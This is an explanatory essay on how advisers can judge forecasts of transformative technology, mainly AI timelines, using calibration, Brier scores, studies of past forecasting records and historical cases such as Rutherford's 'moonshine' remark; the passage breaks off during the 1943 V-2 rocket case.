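# Judging forecasts of transformative technology: how advisers can avoid both hype and dismissal

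## What an adviser is asked to judge

Technology forecasting means predicting what a new technology will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Governments, companies and funders commission such forecasts, or read them in the press, and then ask an adviser whether to act on them. The adviser usually has to judge someone else's forecast using the evidence available, before a decision is due. Advisers faced this task with electricity, nuclear power and the internet, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

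In an invented example, a minister brings an adviser a claim in December 2026. It says that by the end of 2028, AI systems will complete a month of skilled software work (167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year) unaided four times in five, and the country will have a fifth fewer programming jobs than at the end of 2026. The minister wants to know whether this is true. Nobody can know yet, but the adviser can estimate how probable the example claim is, starting by breaking it into parts.

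### Two claims joined by an "and"

The part about a month of software work is a capability claim, a claim about what a technology will be able to do. The part about jobs is an effect claim, about how people's use of the technology will change the economy or society. The two claims need different evidence and can come true years apart.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides the path from an invention to its consequences into three stages. Capability comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms have built the ability into widely used products and workflows, but broad effects have yet to appear. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable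 at a significant scale. The software half of the example claim belongs to the capability stage and the jobs half to societal transformation, so the minister's sentence leaves out deployment.

Computer scientists mostly forecast what a technology will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast its effects. So, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher may predict artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2030, an economist may predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

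Either half of the example claim can come true without the other. A laboratory may have a system in 2028 that does a month's work while most firms still employ the programmers they had. Or a recession may remove a fifth of programming jobs while AI systems still fail at month-long tasks. The headcount would then fall as the minister was told, but not because of AI. Employment statistics will show whether the headcount fell, but the cause will still be open to argument, so the adviser should agree with the minister beforehand whether they mean the headcount or the cause.

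Joining the two halves also makes the forecast less likely to be true. For example, if an adviser gave the capability half a 30% chance and the jobs half a 10% chance, the whole claim would have at most a 10% chance, or 3% if the halves were independent.

At least the example claim has numbers and a date. If the minister had said "AI will transform software", there would be nothing to judge. That claim has no date, so it can never fail, and no threshold, so one person can call it true already while another denies it in 2040. An adviser who gave it a 90% probability would not be committing to anything that could be checked. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth setting out even when any particular one is unlikely.

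Professionals make this mistake too. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), objects that the prediction comes without a definition, so nobody can say what would make it correct. Benaich's survey is otherwise stricter than most. It scores its own predictions a year later, and a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not just the easiest. By that rule, the example claim fails if the capability arrives but the jobs remain, which is a good reason to score the two parts separately as well.

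Even a fairly concrete prediction can turn out to be ambiguous. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its forecaster's January prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction looked plainly wrong, but on a closer look the result was less clear than the forecaster had assumed.

### Hype, dismissal and luck

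Hype is giving a claim of change a higher probability, or an earlier date, than the evidence available at the time supports, and dismissal is giving it a lower probability or a later date. An adviser can apply these definitions before the outcome is known. They are more useful than the common practice of calling a forecast hype once it has failed, which tends to come too late to help an adviser and confuses bad judgement with bad luck.

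In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of buying into the hype of AI company chiefs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back and concluded that he had been too slow. This gives his critics a reason to re-examine their judgment, but it does not by itself show that they were dismissive. That depends on what the evidence supported in March 2025, before the next eighteen months of progress.

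The same reasoning applies to an adviser who gives a low number. Suppose the adviser gives the jobs half of the example claim a 20% chance, and by the end of 2028 the jobs have gone. That outcome would refute only an adviser who had called it impossible, even though newspapers will report that this one got it wrong. A 20% forecast means that things like this happen one time in five, and this may be one of those times.

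Suppose a colleague had told the minister 90%, and by January 2029 the claim about programming jobs has come true. This counts somewhat in the colleague's favour, because the colleague gave the event a higher probability than the adviser did. But one outcome is far too little evidence to judge either of them by. If a hundred people had answered by tossing a coin, about fifty of them would also have been right. Suppose, then, that both had judged fifty claims of this sort, including the one about programming jobs, and that ten came true. If the adviser gave each claim 20% and the colleague gave each 90%, the adviser expected ten to come true and the colleague expected forty-five.

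The fifty claims can show a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. An adviser can check this by collecting all the forecasts of 70% and counting how many came true. If only half did, the forecaster was overconfident; if nine in ten did, the forecaster was too timid. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because someone who gives every bold claim a 20% chance may be perfectly calibrated and still not help the minister tell one claim from another. Scoring rules such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes) therefore reward both calibration and the ability to distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones.

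Checking calibration requires many forecasts that have already come due. There are none for AGI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones. The example claim is easier to check, because it comes due in two years and employment statistics will settle half of it.

### Dates that answer different questions

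The minister's question is pressing because informed people give answers that call for quite different policies. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put his median date for automated coding (the date by which he thinks it as likely as not) at mid-2028, and Lifland put his at mid-2030. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for AGI. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that some experts say superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as next year. A student who starts a computing degree in autumn 2027 would graduate after Kokotajlo's date and about two decades before the panel's.

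Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives his definition. Set beside the others, it looks like this:

| Forecast | What has to be true | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
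| AGI, Hassabis (Free Press Journal) | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AGI, expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 survey (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
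| Full automation of labour, same survey (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines can take over all human occupations | 2116 |

The two bottom rows are the clearest evidence that the wording of a question changes the dates people forecast. Both come from the same survey of AI researchers in the same year, yet their medians are 69 years apart.

The top row is the easiest to misread. Although it mentions layoffs, it is a claim about capability in a single occupation. It describes what a company would prefer if it had to choose, and it could come true without anyone losing a job. A minister could easily mistake it for the jobs half of the example claim. In a later update, the AI Futures Project added that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, so they are not forecasts of what will happen all things considered.

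The panel's 2050 carries conditions of its own. Beyond ability, the system must be on sale and affordable, which takes the definition part of the way into deployment. More than half the panellists must also agree that AGI exists. And the year is an answer to a conditional question: *if* this happens before 2100, when? The median expert gave that "if" 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly two in five. (The figure is rough because the two medians need not belong to the same person.)

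A definition can also be too strict in one respect and too loose in another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus on both counts. The question includes robotics, which an AI could lack while doing most remote office work, but leaves out the ability to pursue long projects, which such work requires. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that individual forecasters often change their definition from one forecast to the next, so an adviser cannot assume that a new date reflects a new view of the technology.

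Differing definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Hassabis's demanding "Einstein Test" would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that passed would presumably satisfy much of the panel's definition, yet Hassabis's date is some twenty years earlier than the panel's. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An adviser who writes the definition next to every date will still find a good deal of real disagreement.

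### Pressure from both sides

An adviser who takes the example claim seriously risks looking foolish. Officials remember technologies that came to nothing, and respectable advice favours caution. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, warns that fear of missing out leads organisations to adopt tools too early and end up with costly ones that underperform. Coyne adds that many companies' claims about their current products are really claims about future ones. This advice is sound for somebody buying software in 2026, but it has much less bearing on a claim about 2028, which is openly about the future and which no test of today's product can settle.

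An adviser who dismisses the claim risks being blamed for missing a warning. Governments plan for a terrorist attack on the scale of September 2001 even when they think one unlikely, and after a disaster an inquiry will ask who knew. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers, accepts that some scepticism is warranted but argues that many dismissive arguments underestimate AI, and it predicts transformative effects within years rather than decades. Two briefs with "AI hype" in their titles, written for much the same readers, therefore lean in opposite directions, and an adviser could cite one or the other to defend either answer.

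Most of the information comes from people with a stake in it. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most in AI often make the most aggressive claims about dates, and that the laboratories hold the best data on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His date could still be right, but the minister was part of the audience he meant to influence.

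Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the assumptions behind AI policy are rarely neutral and tend to serve particular interests. It recommends flagging each one as an assumption. This applies to dismissal as much as to hype, since a firm that opposes new rules benefits from the view that little will change, as does a finance ministry with no money for retraining.

Being vague is safest for the adviser personally. The statement "AI may bring significant disruption to the software sector" can't be proved wrong, but it gives the minister nothing to act on. An adviser who writes "20% by the end of 2028" will look wrong one time in five even if the number is exactly right.

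## How technology forecasts are scored, and how past ones did

One outcome cannot settle whether 20% was a good forecast. But once a forecaster has given probabilities to several events, and everyone knows which of them happened, scoring the forecaster takes only arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score, which has this formula:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if event i happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

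Suppose an adviser gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first happens. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.137. Most of that penalty comes from the 60% forecast. The adviser still did better than someone who said 50% every time, who would score 0.25 whatever happened. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast of something that never happens scores 0.81, as much as eighty-one 90% forecasts that come true combined.

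Advisers also get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If an adviser believes that the jobs half of the example claim has a 20% chance, and reports 20%, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Reporting 5% to please a sceptical minister worsens the expected score to 0.18, and reporting 50% worsens it to 0.25. More generally, someone who believes q but states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". Counting how often a forecaster was "right" lacks this property. It treats 20% and 0% alike as a "no", so an adviser who believes 20% can report 0% without getting a worse score.

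### Calibrated but uninformative

The calibration table below is for an invented forecaster with a hundred forecasts that have come due.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

This forecaster is overconfident at the top of the scale, where events forecast at 90% happened only 75% of the time. The gap in the 10% row is too small to be meaningful, since one event fewer would have eliminated it. A client who hears "90%" from this forecaster should probably plan on a chance closer to 75%.

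A rival who said 43% for each of the same hundred events would be perfectly calibrated, because 43 of them happened, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell one event from another. The rival's Brier score would be 0.245, barely better than the score for saying 50% every time, while the overconfident forecaster's is a better 0.198.

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the record of long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, notes that a forecaster can look well calibrated simply by predicting with 50% confidence that a fair coin will land heads. He also warns against comparing the Brier scores of people who answered different questions, because the scores depend partly on how hard the questions are. Weather forecasters may well score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their subject is easier.

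### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Technology forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so researchers who check their work mostly count how many forecasts came true. The best-known list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It contains a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely to arrive before the century ended.

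Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list after the date had passed. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts from a range of scientific fields independently rated every prediction on a five-point scale: 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to the home, and some of its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

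Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communications came true, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright's explanation is that capabilities in computing were already rising steadily in 1967 and costs were falling.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list of a hundred predictions. This could mean several things, but they also listed 25 "less likely" predictions, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have put each of the hundred likelier predictions above 83%. He concludes that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, and that they were hugely overconfident.

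The Brier score gives an idea of how much this confidence hurt Kahn and Wiener's accuracy. Had they put 90% on every item, with 45 coming true, they would have scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Even at 65%, the low end of a more lenient reading that Muehlhauser considers, they would have scored 0.29. Yet about four in five of their items on computing and communications came true. The list contained real foresight, but Kahn and Wiener undermined it by being almost equally sure of every item.

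### What counts as a success

Albright's panel asked whether what was forecast had happened by 2000. Researchers using different criteria and different sets of forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) reports success rates at the low end. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this test, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

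Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, set a much easier test. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit where it existed in part. A technology counted as existing if somebody in a technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, put it on sale, or begun using it experimentally. The statements scored 0.76 on average.

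So forecasts of 20 to 30 years in one study appear to have done five times as well as forecasts of more than ten years in the other. Part of the difference arises because Kott and Perconti count a technology that arrived ten years ahead of a 25-year forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues count it as a failure. In their Army study, Kott and Perconti also tested only capability, deliberately ignoring how far armies had adopted a technology because they reasoned that adoption depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Their figure of 0.76 is therefore evidence about claims like the software half of the example claim, but almost no evidence about claims like the jobs half.

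Kott and Perconti report three success rates from the same data. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the statements were at least half right. The highest figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to a field where research had advanced significantly and was still going on. It may reassure a research funder, but an adviser who needs a date shouldn't rely on it, because it counts as successes some forecasts of technologies that nobody has yet built.

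The example claim shows how much depends on such details. The minister heard it in December 2026, two years before its deadline, so the 30% rule would allow about seven months on either side of the end of 2028. Under that rule, the forecast would fail if a system that can do a month of software work appeared in March 2028, because that is too early, but would succeed if the system appeared in June 2029. The minister, who was told "by the end of 2028", would consider the forecast right in the first case and wrong in the second.

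### Methods, horizons and dates

The studies mostly agree about methods. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters who used quantitative methods were more accurate than those who used qualitative ones. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested whether the pattern held outside technology. The team took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and Kahn and Wiener's book, on subjects from population and energy to the economy. They could verify 435 of these and used 423 in the statistical analysis. Forecasts based on trends, whether quantitative or qualitative, were more accurate than expert opinion. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate, which is a reason for extra caution about the jobs half of the example claim.

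In the data that Fye and colleagues studied, expert opinion predicted more events that eventually took place than any other method, but it was worse at dating them. Fye and colleagues infer that experts are best at judging whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for estimating when. An adviser could therefore ask software engineers whether an AI system will ever complete a month of work unaided, and use measured trends to estimate the date.

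The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that they do. Mullins compared forecasts of ten years, of 11 to 20 years and of more than 20, and found no difference in accuracy. Both results can be true, because Mullins looked only at long forecasts and would miss a drop in accuracy that happens mostly within the first ten or so years. The 30% rule also allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A 20-year forecast can be off by six years in either direction, but a ten-year forecast by only three.

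Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, despite their reputation for promising things too soon. Mullins reports the same for long-term forecasts as a whole. These findings don't support routinely adding five years to every forecast date to correct for hype.

However, Mullins measures the error in a date as the gap between the predicted year and the year the event occurred, which excludes forecasts of events that have not happened, such as human hibernation by 2000. If forecasters are early as often as they are late about things that do happen, but also predict many things that never happen, they still promise too much overall. An adviser should therefore apply the balance between early and late forecasts only to technologies that are likely to arrive at some point.

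The difference in accuracy between fields has the broadest support. Kott and Perconti's assessors gave an average score of 0.87 to statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 to statements about weapons, vehicles and protection. If statements that were at least half right count as successes, the first group had 36 out of 38 and the second had 30 out of 43, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Albright found much the same in the forecasts of 1967, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. This is only weak evidence for the software half of the example claim, because nobody knows whether the forecasters in these fields were more skilful or had easier questions.

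### Why these studies teach less than they seem to

Muehlhauser hoped this research would show how far a funder should rely on forecasts of ten years or more, and he commissioned Mullins's study for that purpose. But in his review for Open Philanthropy, he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of the research.

Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle to scoring a forecast. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because it gave no standard for reliability. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but Mullins's team could find figures only for other years, in sources that also left unclear what counts as a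 city, so the team had to guess. It verified just 57% of the forecasts it had thought assessable. Those may differ from the rest, because forecasts about things that statistical agencies count are easier to verify and may well be easier to make.

Missing probabilities are a bigger problem. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most of the old forecasters gave no number, or wrote "likely", which readers interpret very differently. Researchers sometimes remove what hedges there were. Kott and Perconti rewrote statements of the form "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" as plain assertions that X would be available by 2020. They had to do something like this to grade the forecasts, but it meant that forecasters who had been careful about uncertainty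 got no credit for it.

Technology forecasts usually lack a baseline, meaning the score that somebody with no special insight would have got. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could calculate one in his studies of political forecasting because each question had a fixed set of possible answers. If a country's borders can expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guesser is right one time in three. Nobody can calculate the same figure for a list of inventions, because nobody knows how often a random guesser would have predicted satellite television. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser finds the model of guessing behind that result unconvincing. An unadjusted success rate depends heavily on how bold the predictions were, so an adviser can't judge the forecasters' skill from it alone.

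Muehlhauser also questions whether the choice of method caused the differences in accuracy, since no one assigned forecasters to methods at random. People tend to use quantitative methods where they have long series of numbers, and quantities with such records may be easier to predict by any method. He adds that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since they seldom planned to check the results, and that today's forecasters may work quite differently from those of 1967. Tetlock's experiments avoid most of these problems, but when he published his main results in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

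Kott and Perconti point out that all of these studies start with predictions, so a technology that nobody predicted cannot lower anyone's score. They say that missing such a technology is just as serious for an army as a false alarm. Starting with predictions also means that this research tests promises much more thoroughly than dismissals, because few people publish lists of what will not be invented.

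These objections weaken the overall accuracy figures more than the comparisons between fields. When the same judges apply the same rule to forecasts about computing and weapons, and the computing forecasts score much higher, a lenient rule can't easily explain the difference. But "76% of long-range forecasts come true" means very little unless readers also know the scoring rule and the questions.

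### Two verdicts on the futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, answered a common objection to his view that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, which was that people who predict the distant future are generally wrong. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to check the forecasting record of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions.

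Arb gathered about a third of the three men's non-fiction, ignored the fiction, and graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky kept those with a time span of at least 30 years. To get a success rate, he divided the number of right predictions by the total number of right and wrong ones, leaving out the ambiguous or near-miss group. The last two columns below show the success rate if that whole group is counted as wrong, and if it is counted as right.

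| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Middle group counted as wrong | Middle group counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky considers Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious, and the record as a whole fine. Some of the hits are hard to attribute to luck, such as Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky also argues that overconfidence is a separate fault from being unable to foresee anything, and that past forecasters were mostly guilty of overconfidence. The score of Kahn and Wiener's list supports this.

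Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, a distinction that matters for the example claim. Across the three writers, leaving out the middle group, 110 of 216 capability predictions were right (51%), compared with 61 of 173 predictions about economic and cultural effects (35%). Each writer was right more often about capabilities than about effects. Clarke made most of the predictions, and the two sets may differ in difficulty, but an adviser would expect capability predictions to do better if effects depend on capabilities and on much else.

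Less than three months later, the software engineer Dan Luu published a long review that reached the opposite verdict. He took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. He counted near misses as wrong and did not score claims that something "may" happen. Patrick Dixon did best among the futurists whose predictions were concrete enough to score, getting about 10% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his book that Luu read.

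Luu graded 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as correct, while Kurzweil claims 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeats Kurzweil's figure, saying that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the rate is 78%. Luu found 59 predictions he could grade in the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, and marked four as right. Including every arguable case raises that to seven out of 62. Luu's list omits some of Kurzweil's 147 predictions, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but it is very hard to see how that alone could explain the gap. Luu also notes that the few correct predictions were mostly dull, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used.

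Other graders' scores fall between the two, though much closer to Luu's. Karnofsky cites an assessment in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true. Luu objects that this adds up votes from people who skipped many of the questions. When he averages the votes for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 come out as plainly true.

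Futurists tend to grade their own forecasts generously. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, written about 15 years before 2025, Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for that year that he and two colleagues had made in the 1990s. One was that energy use per person in the advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he graded the forecast "on track" because he saw a sense of limits emerging in public opinion.

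Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in much the same way, by dropping near misses and treating vague predictions as comparable to precise ones. The complaint about near misses is fair, but it makes less difference overall than Luu's tone suggests. Even if every ambiguous prediction and near miss is counted as wrong, Asimov and Clarke still score 35% and 40%, and Luu agrees that the three writers beat the futurists he assessed by a good margin. The complaint matters more in the small categories. Karnofsky credits Asimov with 83% on difficult technology predictions that gave a date, based on five right and one wrong. Counting another four that were ambiguous or near misses as wrong lowers the rate to 50%.

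The complaint about vagueness is the stronger one, because it casts doubt on the forecasts that were marked right. Luu quotes Asimov's statement that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Arb marked it as unambiguously right. Luu would not have scored it, because it would have been just as true if nothing had happened.

Neither sample represents everyone who thinks hard about the future. Luu's list favours people who make a living from bold visions. Karnofsky's three writers may still be famous partly because they imagined the future well, as one reader of his essay pointed out. Luu also looked at a few people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, mostly over five to ten years. Luu admits that choosing them from memory introduces a bias, but he noticed that the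 futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything, while the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and went back over their own mistakes. An adviser can check a forecaster for both of these traits before any outcome is known.

### One prediction, three grades

In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first graded this "right", apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. A reader objected in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that Heinlein had meant active control of the planes by a central computer, which does not exist. Arb's data collector agreed that the grade was a mistake and changed it to "ambiguous". The reader replied that he would call it a full miss.

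The disagreement in this exchange was about the scoring rule, not the facts of air traffic control. A judge who asks whether Heinlein had the general idea will think of autopilots, radar and computerised control rooms, and mark him right, while one who holds him to the words "all aircraft" will mark him wrong. The strict reading fits the wording better, and Heinlein himself supported it when he wrote in 1980 that such a totally automated system "ought to be built". Under Karnofsky's formula, labelling the prediction "ambiguous" removes it from the calculation, so Heinlein is not penalised at all, even though the label seems like a compromise. Under Luu's rule, a near miss would count fully against him.

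One prediction among sixty hardly moves a success rate, but a grading rule applies to all sixty. Graders who share a rule still differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model use Arb's scale to grade predictions from an article by Asimov. Ten of these predictions matched ones in Arb's set, and the model gave seven of the ten the same grade as Arb.

The minister's claim could easily lead to the same kind of dispute. Suppose that at the end of 2028 AI systems complete 130-hour software tasks four times in five and programming jobs have fallen by 18%, against the 167 hours and 20% in the claim. On Arb's scale that might be a near miss, which Karnofsky would leave out of the count. Luu would call it wrong, and whoever made the claim would no doubt call it essentially correct. The adviser can prevent the dispute by writing down in December 2026, next to the probability,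 that a fall of 18% counts as a miss.

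## Why confident dismissals go wrong

Researchers have success rates for promises about technology but none for dismissals, so advisers have to study individual cases to learn how dismissals fail, and ask what the sceptic could have known at the time. In three well-documented cases, from physics in 1933, military intelligence in 1943 and AI research in 1973, an eminent scientist rejected a technology or a line of research and was partly right.

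### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, described to the British Association for the Advancement of Science a quarter of a century of work on turning one element into another. According to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people who hoped to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". The physicist O. W. Richardson had told the same association in 1921 that atomic energy would give people an "illimitable" supply of power if they could control it, as the New Zealand Herald reported in *Energy in the Atom*.

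Rutherford had good reason to doubt this. Physicists broke up nuclei mainly by firing charged particles at them. A hit could release more energy than the particle had carried, but charged particles lose energy to the atoms they pass, and thousands stopped for each one that hit a nucleus. Experimenters therefore put in far more energy than they got out. Each new reaction also needed a new particle from outside.

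Accounts differ on how much Rutherford ruled out. The historian Badash (1986) quotes him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal". The Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), ran the news under the words "A theory exploded" and told readers that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. *Nature*'s reporter also left out the qualification, so the exact words remain uncertain. Rutherford's remark was true if he limited it to present means, but without that limit it covered all future physics and was wrong within ten years. An adviser who hears that an expert has called something impossible should look for the original sentence, because "not with present methods" easily turns into "never" when other people repeat it.

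Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Berlin, read about the speech in *The Times*. He already knew H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which predicted atomic energy and atomic bombs, but he recalls in *England 1933-1938* that it had not occurred to him that the prophecy might come true. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his own idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke.

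Szilard thought of using neutrons. A neutron has no electric charge, so it loses little energy to the electrons it passes and can travel until it meets a nucleus. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released energy and two more neutrons, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four neutrons, and so on. Ten doublings give about a thousand neutrons, and twenty give about a million. Such a chain reaction would supply its own neutrons, so the experimenter would no longer have to fire thousands of particles for each one that hit a nucleus.

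Szilard did not know of an element that behaved this way. He tried beryllium first and it failed, a fellow physicist recalled in an interview for Web of Stories. The discovery of uranium fission in late 1938 gave him a better candidate, though nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released extra neutrons. The first self-sustaining chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

In 1933, then, it would have been reasonable to give atomic power within five years a very low probability. But "moonshine" was too strong, because physicists already had much of what they needed. They knew that nuclei held the energy, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Rutherford's speech even discussed the neutron's promise as a research tool. Physicists still lacked a reaction that multiplied neutrons, but no law of physics ruled one out. Rutherford had met this kind of doubt himself. According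 to *Nature*'s reporter, Lord Kelvin, a famous physicist of an earlier generation, read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and remained unconvinced that elements could change.

### The wrong rocket

In 1943 British officials had to judge whether Germany was building a rocket that could hit London. Germany was building one, later known as the V-2, which had flown about 120 miles on 3 October 1942. An anonymous letter had told the British in November 1939 about rocket experiments and about a research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. But according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, they heard almost nothing more about the rockets for three years.

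Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, led an inquiry and became fairly certain that the rocket existed. Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science, was convinced that it could not exist. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, he argued that a rocket of this kind would need enormous thrust to take off, which only an enormous charge of solid fuel could provide. The rocket would therefore have to be very large and would need a conspicuous gun or ramp to launch it, and nobody had found one.

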